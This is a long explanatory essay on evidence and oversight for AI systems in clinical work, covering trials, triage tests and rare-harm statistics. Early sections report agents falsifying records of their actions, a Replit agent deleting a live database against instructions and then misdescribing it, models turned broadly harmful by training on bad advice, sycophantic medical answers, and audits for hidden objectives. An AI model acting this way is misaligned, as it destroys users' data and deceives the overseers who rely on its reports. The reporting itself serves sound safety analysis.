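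Many of the Hugging Face agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries, though the ones they found were small and obvious experiments. The agents seemed uninterested in hiding their reasoning, perhaps because, as one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" We can't rely on future agents to make the same assumption.

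The investigators also had around 1,300 transcripts, many on the order of millions of words long, which was far too much for people to read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse them. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Bad medical advice and agreeable answers

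Some of the clearest experiments on how bad conduct spreads from one subject to others use medical training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) further trained ordinary language models on conversations in which an assistant gives harmful medical advice. They then asked the models open questions unrelated to medicine, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Some models gave malicious or dangerous answers up to 40% of the time while remaining almost perfectly coherent. Training on risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports had a similar effect.

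This complicates the staged view because a program's bad conduct may carry over from one task to many others, even if its skill does not. A company that trained its triage assistant on carelessly chosen records could, in principle, make the same model behave worse when it handles billing. However, the researchers chose their data to cause harm, and nobody appears to have documented this happening by accident in a clinical product.

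A more everyday failure is agreeing with people who are wrong. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao, Sasse and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write medical text that made no sense. One request claimed that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen, the same drug, instead. The models could match the two names when asked directly, yet some of them wrote the misleading note every time. The models became much better at rejecting such requests when they were told they could refuse and reminded to recall the relevant facts first. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are probably out of date.

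The study separates ability from integrity in a setting familiar to doctors. An exam would have shown that the models knew the drugs, but not that they set this knowledge aside to please the person asking. The woman who wants her lisinopril renewed might insist that her kidneys are fine and she doesn't need another blood test. Good results with patients who answer the questions politely would not show how the software would respond to her.

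### Agents in law and infrastructure

Other professions are already finding out how far limiting an AI system's permissions can reduce the need to predict its behaviour. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system takes no step without the client's approval and cannot propose case law, which language models are prone to invent. Named solicitors remain accountable for the service. The system is roughly A2 on the autonomy scale, and the regulator did not have to decide whether it would behave well if left alone.

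In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was building an application with an AI agent made by the company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore it. The agent had exceeded its authority and misdescribed what had happened, two faults that OpenAI later reported in GPT-6.1 Astra. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company moved to separate live databases from the ones its agents work on.

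Agents that move money present several difficulties at once. A payment may be impossible to reverse, and a fraudulent supplier has an incentive to write messages that push the agent towards a mistake, as agents on OpenAI's message board pushed one another. The agent may also harm people or companies that never agreed to rely on it, as happened to Hugging Face, and who should compensate them is a separate question.

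### What would count as enough

People who hold this view want a safety case that covers the agent's dispositions as well as its results. Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer of advanced AI could make:

- the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried
- outside controls would stop it
- it could cause one but would not, because it is trustworthy
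- credible AI advisers, themselves shown to be trustworthy, judge it safe

Clymer and colleagues wrote about catastrophes, but the same arguments apply to an agent that pays invoices. A firm can argue that the agent is unable to do serious damage, or that it would be stopped in time, without knowing the agent's dispositions. If the agent can do serious damage and nobody can be sure of stopping it in time, the firm needs the third argument, that the agent would not do such damage even if it could. No one yet knows how to make that argument well, because an agent may behave well in tests only because it recognises that it is being tested.

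People who hold this view therefore place some hope in examining a model's internal workings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice, including bad health advice. They found that a pattern of internal activity, which they linked to a "toxic persona", predicted whether a model would misbehave in this way. Training a damaged model on a few hundred examples of good conduct was enough to restore it. A hospital's supplier could in principle look for such a pattern before each update. But the researchers knew what kind of fault they had created, and showing that a model has no faults of kinds nobody has thought of is much harder.

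Access makes a large difference to what examiners can find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a deliberately flawed model without telling them the flaw, which was a hidden objective. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team had only the access a customer has, and did not find it. One experiment with four teams proves little by itself.

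This is the main reason for wanting outside evaluators to work inside AI laboratories. The Hugging Face investigation was a small trial of the idea. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment and read over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI set the period they examined, and the two sides agreed on seven questions beforehand. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They could not run the model that had done most of the damage. They also had no mandate to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour, which are the questions someone deciding whether to trust the next model would most want answered.

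METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI has conceded the industry does "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such misbehaviour. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and committed his company to embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Evaluators who are present before a release could have seen the May warnings that month, but they would depend on the company's goodwill for access unless a law or binding agreement guaranteed it.

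### When permissions are narrow

Makers of clinical software can reply that hardly any of this applies to them. If Doctronic's program can only approve renewals or refer patients, the worst it can do is approve every request, and the company can estimate that harm without predicting how the program will behave. Nolla's software can do even less damage because it only chooses among eight acne creams and gels. Requiring either company to explain the internals of a language model would make patients wait years longer and add little safety.

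The reply is right when something outside the model enforces the limits and the worst permitted action is tolerable. Safety researchers mostly agree. AISI concluded from its own incident that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Limiting what a system can reach is usually easier and more certain than establishing what it is disposed to do. Replit also responded to its deleted database by limiting access.

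But a written limit is only as reliable as its enforcement. OpenAI meant its agents to be isolated and offline, but they were neither. A renewal program that runs on a general-purpose model, reads health records and sends messages to pharmacies may be able to do much more than the few things it is permitted to do. Its makers would have to test what it can do before relying on the written limits.

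Narrow permissions also don't prevent bad conduct within them. A program that can only approve or refer can still approve too readily when a patient insists, or when its makers have tuned it to refer fewer people. The company could test for this without access to the model's internals. It could have actors play patients who plead, lie or get angry, compare the results with those for patients who don't, and repeat the test after each update. An agent that books appointments, follows up with insurers, answers patients and pays suppliers is harder to test, because nobody can list everything it might do in a month, and the most harmful actions may be ones it has never had occasion to try.

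## How well AI systems do clinical work with real patients

Limiting what an AI clinician may do makes its mistakes less dangerous, but patients also need it to do its permitted work well. Published results seem to conflict on whether AI systems can. A Microsoft system correctly diagnosed hard cases four times as often as doctors did. But when clinics in Kenya gave some of their clinicians an AI adviser, those clinicians' patients recovered at about the same rate as other patients.

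The two studies tested different things. The table puts the main kinds of evidence in order, starting with the furthest from independent practice.

| Kind of evidence | What the AI does | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and written cases | Answers from facts that someone has already collected | Getting those facts from a patient |
| Simulated patients | Questions an actor or another program | Real illness, and people who forget things or panic |
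| Retrospective comparison | Works on past cases that doctors have already handled | What patients would have done with its advice |
| Supervised use | Works with real patients while a clinician can step in | What happens when nobody steps in |
| Autonomous use | Acts on real patients by itself | Rare harms, and patients unlike those in the study |

A model that diagnoses written cases well can still leave many real patients without the right care. Suppose it names the right illness in 95% of written cases. If only 80% of real patients mention the symptom it needs, and only 80% of those who get correct advice follow it, about 61% end up with the right care. A perfect model would raise that to just 64%, because most of the loss comes from patients not mentioning the symptom or not following the advice.

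### Written cases

The Microsoft result, which CMS cites in its roadmap, comes from Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. The participant reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a diagnosis. One language model has the case file and reveals only what the participant asks for, and another grades the final answer.

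Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, for example, and another objects to expensive tests. Its most accurate version, running on OpenAI's o3, solved 85.5% of the cases, with tests that would have cost about $7,200 per patient. A cheaper version solved 79.9% for about $2,400. The 21 British and American doctors who did the same exercise solved 19.9% on average, for about $3,000, and the best of them solved 41%.

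The doctors were at a severe disadvantage. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, partly because the published answers are online. All 21 were generalists, who would normally have sent many of these patients to a specialist. The study therefore shows that the system can draw on far more knowledge of rare conditions than a generalist can recall unaided, but it doesn't show how the system compares with a doctor working normally.

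None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial illness, so the study could not measure false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 people who see a doctor about a headache have a brain tumour. A system that flags nine of those ten would score 90% on a test made up only of tumour cases. If it also flagged 5% of the other 9,990, about 500 people would have scans they didn't need. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the system's advantage extends to everyday illness.

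Researchers tend to test new models on written cases long before they test them with patients. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared a medical system called Doctorina with physicians and with four general models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 150 cases. The main clinic studies below used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which are much older. Their results may understate what current models can do, but a newer model would not necessarily have done better with the same patients.

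### Sending emergencies to hospital

Tests with written cases have also exposed serious weaknesses. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, and researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested how well it judged urgency. According to TechBriefly (2026), they wrote 60 scenarios in 21 specialties, and three physicians agreed on how urgent each one was. The researchers ran each scenario under 16 conditions, changing details such as the patient's race or insurance, for 960 interactions in total. The tool had to choose between staying at home, a routine appointment, an appointment within 24 to 48 hours, and the emergency room.

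ChatGPT Health chose too low a level of urgency for 52% of the emergencies it assessed. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that it recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days, to see someone in the next day or two. It also sent about 65% of the non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). If OpenAI only made it more cautious, the tool would send even more non-urgent cases to a doctor.

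In one scenario, the tool described the signs of early respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. Like the models that wrote the misleading note about Tylenol, it had the relevant information but didn't use it.

The 52% figure is less precise than it would be if the 960 interactions were independent, because they came from only 60 scenarios, and only a fraction of those were emergencies. A real patient might also have added details or asked again. The figure describes the product as it was in early 2026, and OpenAI can replace the underlying model. But the researchers gave the tool a complete and orderly description of each patient, which should have made the task easier than it would be with a patient at home.

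### Actors and simulated patients

When actors play patients, an AI system has to find out what is wrong through conversation. Google built its Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) to do this. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared an early version, which ran on Google's PaLM 2 model, with 20 primary care doctors. Actors played the patients in 159 scenarios and typed to either AMIE or a doctor without knowing which. AMIE diagnosed more accurately, and specialists preferred it on 30 of 32 measures of quality. But typing suits a language model better than it suits a doctor, who is used to seeing and examining patients.

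The advantage disappeared when Google's researchers made the consultation more like a video appointment. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) describes 120 simulated telehealth visits, some with doctors and some with a newer Google system that can see and hear the patient. The doctors equalled or beat the system in every area. They scored 84% to the system's 73% for lists of possible diagnoses, and 90% to its 82% for treatment plans. The widest gaps were in empathy, checking that the patient had understood, and taking a full medical history. With 30 visits in each group, the differences in diagnosis and treatment could partly be chance.

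Results also vary by specialty. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts on simulated psychiatric patients. On objective measures of competence, the trainees scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than Baichuan-M2, the best medical model, and the experts scored 37 points higher. The best models, however, expressed more empathy than the experts and received higher ratings for their treatment choices. Patients might easily prefer a model, even though the models were worse at diagnosis.

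The Decoder reports that German researchers tested an AI agent called MIRA in a simulated hospital, using a sealed copy of an electronic health record. MIRA ordered tests, interpreted the results and wrote prescriptions, choosing from more than 85,000 options. It outperformed doctors at diagnosing conditions such as pancreatic cancer and pneumonia. This is closer to a doctor's whole job than a diagnostic quiz, but because the hospital was simulated, a bad prescription could not harm a patient.

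### When the public uses the model

Actors who have learned a script are unusually good patients, so Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested ordinary people in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 members of the British public written scenarios and asked each person what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they would normally use at home.

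When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The transcripts suggest that both users and models contributed to the failures. Users left out symptoms that mattered, and models sometimes named the right condition among several others, so users had to guess which to believe. Bean and colleagues also had another language model play the patient, but these simulated conversations did not predict how badly real people would do. That is a reason to discount tests in which one program questions another.

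The participants were healthy people imagining an illness, and frightened people in pain might describe their symptoms better or worse. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from users. Even so, the study is the clearest evidence that a developer cannot establish the safety of a public chatbot by testing the model alone. It also weakens the case for using chatbots in place of absent doctors, since people without a doctor have nobody to correct a misunderstanding.

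### Looking back at real visits

Real medical records are messier than written cases. In *Science* in 2026, researchers in Boston reported that a model from OpenAI's o1 series diagnosed emergency patients from their records better than doctors did. In NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, a member of the team, doubted that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. None of the team members NPR quoted thought the findings justified replacing doctors, and they called for trials that follow patients forward in time.

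By contrast, a study in *JAMA Network Open* the same year found that models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early, when several were still possible, according to M3 Global Research. Models may make this error less often when they work from a doctor's notes, because the doctor has already decided which facts matter.

Doctronic's comparison with telehealth clinicians, which the company submitted to Utah, was also a retrospective study of real visits. The company's own research group did the study in July 2025 with researchers from the University of California San Francisco. Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* calls it the first large-scale validation of a fully autonomous AI doctor in real clinical settings. This overstates the study, because clinicians saw all 500 patients and the researchers compared the software's conclusions with the clinicians'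 afterwards.

The software's leading diagnosis differed from the clinician's in 95 of the visits, but its treatment plan differed in only 4, so in at least 91 visits the two disagreed about the most likely illness but agreed on treatment. This is odd but possible, since many urgent-care complaints need the same treatment whatever the exact diagnosis. But a language model did much of the grading, alongside human experts, and it may have counted loosely similar plans as matches. Even if the plans did match, agreement with a clinician doesn't show that patients got better.

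### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google has since tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, between April and November 2025 (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. It asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinic sent their doctor a summary. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

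A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger or distress, but none had to. Supervisors did step in to clarify or correct, for instance when AMIE described a past operation as upcoming. The preprint reports three such remarks. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the version that *The Lancet* published in October 2026 reports one hallucination and clarifications in five cases. One doctor judged a conversation somewhat harmful because AMIE's mention of lymphoma may have frightened the patient, according to Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026).

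The final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of the 98 cases, one of its first three in 75% and one of its first seven in 90%. Physicians who did not know the source of each treatment plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. AMIE achieved these results without being able to examine patients or read their full records.

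These accuracy figures may be somewhat too high. The clinic had sent most doctors AMIE's list before the visit, and in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis. The list might have influenced a doctor's diagnosis, and AMIE would then have got credit for matching a diagnosis it had suggested. AMIE did score somewhat higher in those 52 cases, though they may have been easier.

The patients were also a selected group. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, but only 100 patients completed a conversation. Brodeur and colleagues excluded anyone who needed emergency care, was pregnant, had a mental health complaint or did not speak English as their main language. Patients also had to use a computer rather than a phone. Participants tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients, and a missed detail matters most for older people with several illnesses.

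Doctors said they had read the AMIE summary before 44 of the visits and found it helpful in 33 of them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't support the claim in Google's own notice, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Google has begun a nationwide US trial comparing AI-supported visits with ordinary ones, according to Portfolio's *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026). That trial could test the claim, though a doctor would still see every patient.

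### Penda Health's two studies

The best evidence on how AI affects patients' health comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda gave some of these clinicians AI Consult, a program that runs GPT-4o in the background as they type their notes. It shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision, so the program is at A1 on the autonomy scale.

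*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics in early 2025. Penda gave the decision support program, AI Consult, to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the program. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The program prevented about one diagnostic error per 18 visits. There was a lot to improve, since the results imply that without AI Consult, roughly a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and more than half involved a treatment error.

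OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters. The measured reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians graded the visits and 22% when language models did. This difference is another reason to be cautious about studies that rely on AI graders, such as Doctronic's.

The program's benefit also depended on how Penda managed its use. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many problems uncorrected as those who could not. Penda then coached its staff, appointed people in each clinic to promote the program and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. After that, the difference between the two groups grew.

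In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether the program helps patients, run in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which still used GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients. An expert panel judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

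Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the program reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a range of uncertainty from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, probably because the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. The program might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more.

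Clinicians with the program had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis in their notes, and about the same odds ratio for an appropriate treatment plan. Better decisions may have made little difference to recovery because most patients had infections and minor illnesses that got better anyway. If treatment fails for only 2 patients in 100, halving the failures would help just 1 patient in 100. Patients may also benefit in ways that take longer than 14 days to appear. Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians received no extra incentives to follow the advice.

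Together, the two studies suggest that process measures such as error rates are not a reliable substitute for measuring patients' health. The first study found fewer errors, so it was reasonable to expect healthier patients, but the trial did not confirm this. The trial didn't rule out a benefit, but it makes a large short-term one unlikely in clinics like these. Penda already audits its clinicians regularly, so a clinic with poorer care might gain more.

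AI has not always made doctors with more training more accurate. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in rheumatology of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. The model saved doctors time on each case but did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

### Diabetic eye screening

The FDA authorised an AI system to make a medical judgement by itself as early as April 2018. The system, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. A member of a clinic's staff takes the photographs, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or having another test in a year, without a doctor having to interpret the images.

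The FDA relied on a prospective trial, which Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye disease at 10 ordinary primary care sites. Specialists at an independent reading centre used more detailed images to determine who had the disease. The software detected 87.2% of the patients who had it and cleared 90.7% of those who did not, exceeding the minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set before the trial.

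This trial could justify autonomy because the task was limited. The software answered one yes-or-no question, and an independent referee could check the answer. The developers stopped changing the software before the trial, so the trial tested the version patients would get. It measured accuracy rather than whether patients kept their eyesight, but doctors already knew they could treat this disease if they found it early. Mistakes were also less risky than with most treatments, because a false alarm meant an unnecessary appointment and someone the software missed could be tested again the next year.

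A general AI doctor has few of these advantages. It can receive almost any question and give countless answers, and experts may disagree about which is best. Its makers may also change the model several times a year. The software that reports normal chest x-rays by itself is much more like IDx-DR than AMIE, so its success is little evidence that a chatbot can diagnose new chest pain.

There is still little evidence on language models treating people. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarises a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues of a therapy chatbot. Its users improved more than people on a waiting list. The researchers monitored the conversations, so the trial did not test the chatbot unsupervised. Since people on a waiting list get no help, part of the benefit may have come from receiving any attention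 at all. The trial supports using such a chatbot when the alternative is no treatment, but it doesn't show that the chatbot works as well as a therapist.

### What the evidence supports for each task

None of the studies above tested prescription renewals. The only substantial data on them come from Utah's pilot, where doctors approved every renewal. Those data justify continuing the pilot with doctors reviewing each renewal before it is issued.

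The evidence on triage is the most discouraging. ChatGPT Health missed about half of the emergencies in its test, and people in the Oxford study judged urgency no better with a chatbot than without one. A clinic could still use AI to move patients up the queue, since a nurse would see everyone else in their usual turn. But these results don't support letting a chatbot tell patients they can safely stay home.

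AI's best results are in diagnosis. It has outperformed doctors on written cases and emergency records, and in the Boston clinic it came close to them with less information. These results are good evidence for having AI give doctors and patients a list of possible diagnoses to discuss. The evidence for letting AI act on a diagnosis without a doctor is comparably strong only for narrow questions such as diabetic eye disease, where a fixed program has passed a trial of that exact task.

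Nearly all the evidence on ongoing management, where drugs and tests are adjusted over months, comes from simulations. The exceptions are narrow programs like UpDoc's insulin instructions. AMIE has done well with actors over several visits, and The Decoder reports that its treatment and testing plans were more accurate than doctors'. But errors in long-term care build up slowly, and patients stop taking their tablets or see another doctor who changes the prescription. A 14-day trial or a short session with an actor would miss most of this.

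### Trials that could change minds

People who want a professional to remain in charge argue mainly from blame, values and punishment, so no trial could refute their whole case. But a trial could test the claim that patients need a human to help them work out what they value. Researchers could randomly assign people deciding whether to start a blood thinner to discuss it with either a doctor or an AI, then measure how well they understood the risks and whether they still thought a year later that the choice had suited them. The argument from values would lose most of its force if the AI did as well as the doctor, but would be much stronger if the AI nudged people towards one answer.

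Testing the comparative view would require a trial among people who have no doctor. Half would get an AI clinician immediately, half would get whatever care they could find, and researchers would count serious harms in both groups. If there were clearly more harm in the AI group, the view would be hard to defend. For people who do have doctors, the trial would need three groups: doctor alone, doctor with AI, and AI alone. According to Medical Economics, the August viewpoint in *JAMA* claims that once AI is consistently better than people, their corrections tend to make its results worse. Penda's trial could not test this because it had no group in which the AI worked alone.

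Supporters of staged authority could learn most from a randomised trial of the move to each new stage. Once Doctronic's software qualifies for its second phase, Utah could randomly assign some prescription renewals to review beforehand and others to review afterwards, then give every patient a blood test and blood pressure check three months later. Those tests would detect failing kidneys that both the software and a doctor reading its notes might miss. If the two groups fared equally well, the case for giving the software more authority would rest on patients' health rather than on its agreement with reviewers. Repeating the trial with a second class of drugs would show whether success with the first class predicted success with the second.

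People who worry about an agent's dispositions would consider all of these trials incomplete, because patients who answer honestly would rarely give a system a reason to break a rule. They would want researchers to place actors who plead or lie among the real patients of a live service, without telling the company when they will do so. The system could not easily tell the actors from the patients, so good conduct would be hard to explain as a reaction to being tested. A system that broke a rule for an actor would fail, no matter how good its record with everyone else.

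## How much evidence would show that serious harm is rare enough

A trial with 10,000 patients can show that an AI system helps most of them, but it will probably miss a fault that kills one patient in 20,000. The number of patients needed to rule out such a fault depends on how rare serious harm has to be, which depends on what is at stake in each decision.

### When delegating is worth the risk

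Suppose a right decision by the software gains the patient G, a wrong one loses her L, and not delegating leaves her where she was, at zero. If the software is right with probability p, delegating gains her pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only when

p > L / (G + L)

In an example with invented values, the right acne cream gains a patient 10 points, and the wrong one loses her 5 because it leaves her skin red and peeling for some weeks. The threshold is 5/15, or one third, so software that chose correctly half the time would still do more good than harm. For a blood thinner, a right renewal might also gain 10 points, but a wrong one that led to a serious bleed might lose 99,990. The software would then have to be right more than 99.99% of the time, which allows fewer than one such bleed in 10,000 renewals.

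These thresholds assume that the patient would otherwise get no care. If a doctor would treat her instead, and the doctor's care is worth B points, the software's care has to be worth more than B on average, and the threshold rises to (L + B) / (G + L).

| | Acne cream | Blood thinner |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a right decision (G) | 10 | 10 |
| Loss from a wrong decision (L) | 5 | 99,990 |
| Threshold if she would otherwise get nothing | 33% | 99.99% |
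| Threshold if she would otherwise get care worth 8 | 87% | 99.998% |

The tolerable rate of serious bleeds falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 when a doctor is available. B is negative for a patient who would otherwise run out of the drug and risk a stroke. If B were −10, the tolerable rate would be 2 in 10,000.

The weakest input to the threshold is L, the judgment of how bad a harm is. Two people who agree on all the evidence might differ tenfold on how bad a bleed is, and their tolerable rates would then differ about tenfold. Evaluators also need to count serious harms separately instead of comparing overall accuracy with the threshold, because, as Zabolotnii and colleagues point out, some clinical errors matter far more than others.

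### What a clean record rules out

If an AI system has treated n patients and seriously harmed none of them, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate of serious harm is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

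If the true rate of serious harm is r and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases in a row without serious harm is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, n cases would include at least one serious harm more than 95% of the time. The approximation works well once n is above 30.

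The first stage of Utah's acne pilot has 100 patients, and the first stage of its Doctronic pilot has 250. Even if none of them suffers serious harm, the harm rate could therefore still be up to 3% in the acne pilot and up to 1.2% in the Doctronic pilot. A rate of 1.2% is 120 times the 1 in 10,000 that would be tolerable for the blood thinner. Getting the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without serious harm. If one patient is seriously harmed, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the company needs about 47,000 cases.

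The upper bound isn't a best estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it to be conservative can backfire when the bound feeds into a later decision. If doctors seriously harm 1 patient in 2,000 and an AI system has treated 3,000 without seriously harming any, the rule of three gives the AI an upper bound of 1 in 1,000. The AI then looks twice as dangerous as the doctors, even though they would be expected to harm one or two of the same 3,000 patients. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly criticizes using the rule to compare treatments. A regulator may still reasonably choose to make the company bear the uncertainty, but it should say so.

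### Telling one harm from two

Showing that an AI system is safer than doctors takes many more patients than showing that it is fairly safe, because chance affects the results of both groups. If the two true harm rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of patients in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. For rates of 1 and 2 per 10,000, n is about 235,000 per group, or 470,000 patients in all. Penda's trial in Nairobi had fewer than 10,000. A company that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year and put every one into the trial would need almost five years.

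Big differences are much easier to detect. If doctors harmed 5 patients in 10,000 and the AI harmed 1, a trial with about 29,000 patients per group would be enough. A large trial could therefore realistically show that an AI is far safer or far more dangerous than doctors, but it would probably miss a modest difference in a very rare harm.

### Why agreement with doctors is a poor substitute

Companies like to measure agreement because it gives a same-day result for every case. A program that approves everything can score well on it, as the Utah thresholds showed. Engineers found a further problem when they had separate teams write two or more versions of critical software, hoping that one would be right when another was wrong.

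Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why using several versions of the software helps less than one would expect. Some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle, so if version A fails on an input, version B is more likely to fail on it too. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, add that, at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need, no experiment could justify assuming that the versions fail independently.

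A doctor and a program can share blind spots in the same way. Suppose that 1 request in 100 is hard, and that the software and the reviewing doctor each wrongly approve half of the hard requests and none of the others. Each is then wrong on 1 request in 200. If their mistakes were independent across all requests, both would be wrong together on 1 in 40,000. But because both make mistakes only on hard requests, they are wrong together on 1 in 400, assuming their mistakes are independent within that group. The statistics count each of these dangerous approvals as agreement. The woman whose kidneys are failing without symptoms is one of these hard cases.

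### When the cases aren't independent

The rule of three also treats every case as a fresh draw from the same process. Three things about clinical AI make that doubtful.

The company may update the model. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could be than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure. A company that handled 100,000 renewals a year and updated its model every three months would have 25,000 cases per version, so no version would reach 30,000 cases.

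Patients treated by the same version also share its faults, so a million clean cases on one version are weak evidence about the next. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development method by its past successes. If nothing else is known beforehand, then after n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company that has released nine good updates would have a 10 in 11 chance that the tenth is good too. The remaining 1 in 11 chance of failure is high if the update goes to a million people overnight.

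The patients may also change, from early users of a health app who are in their forties and take one drug to later users who are eighty and take eight. A program's reliability depends on the setting, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to carry an estimate from one setting to another. Even when the patients stay the same, counting every renewal can overstate the evidence. If 3,000 patients each renew ten times and nothing about them changes, the company has 30,000 renewals but only about 3,000 independent cases.

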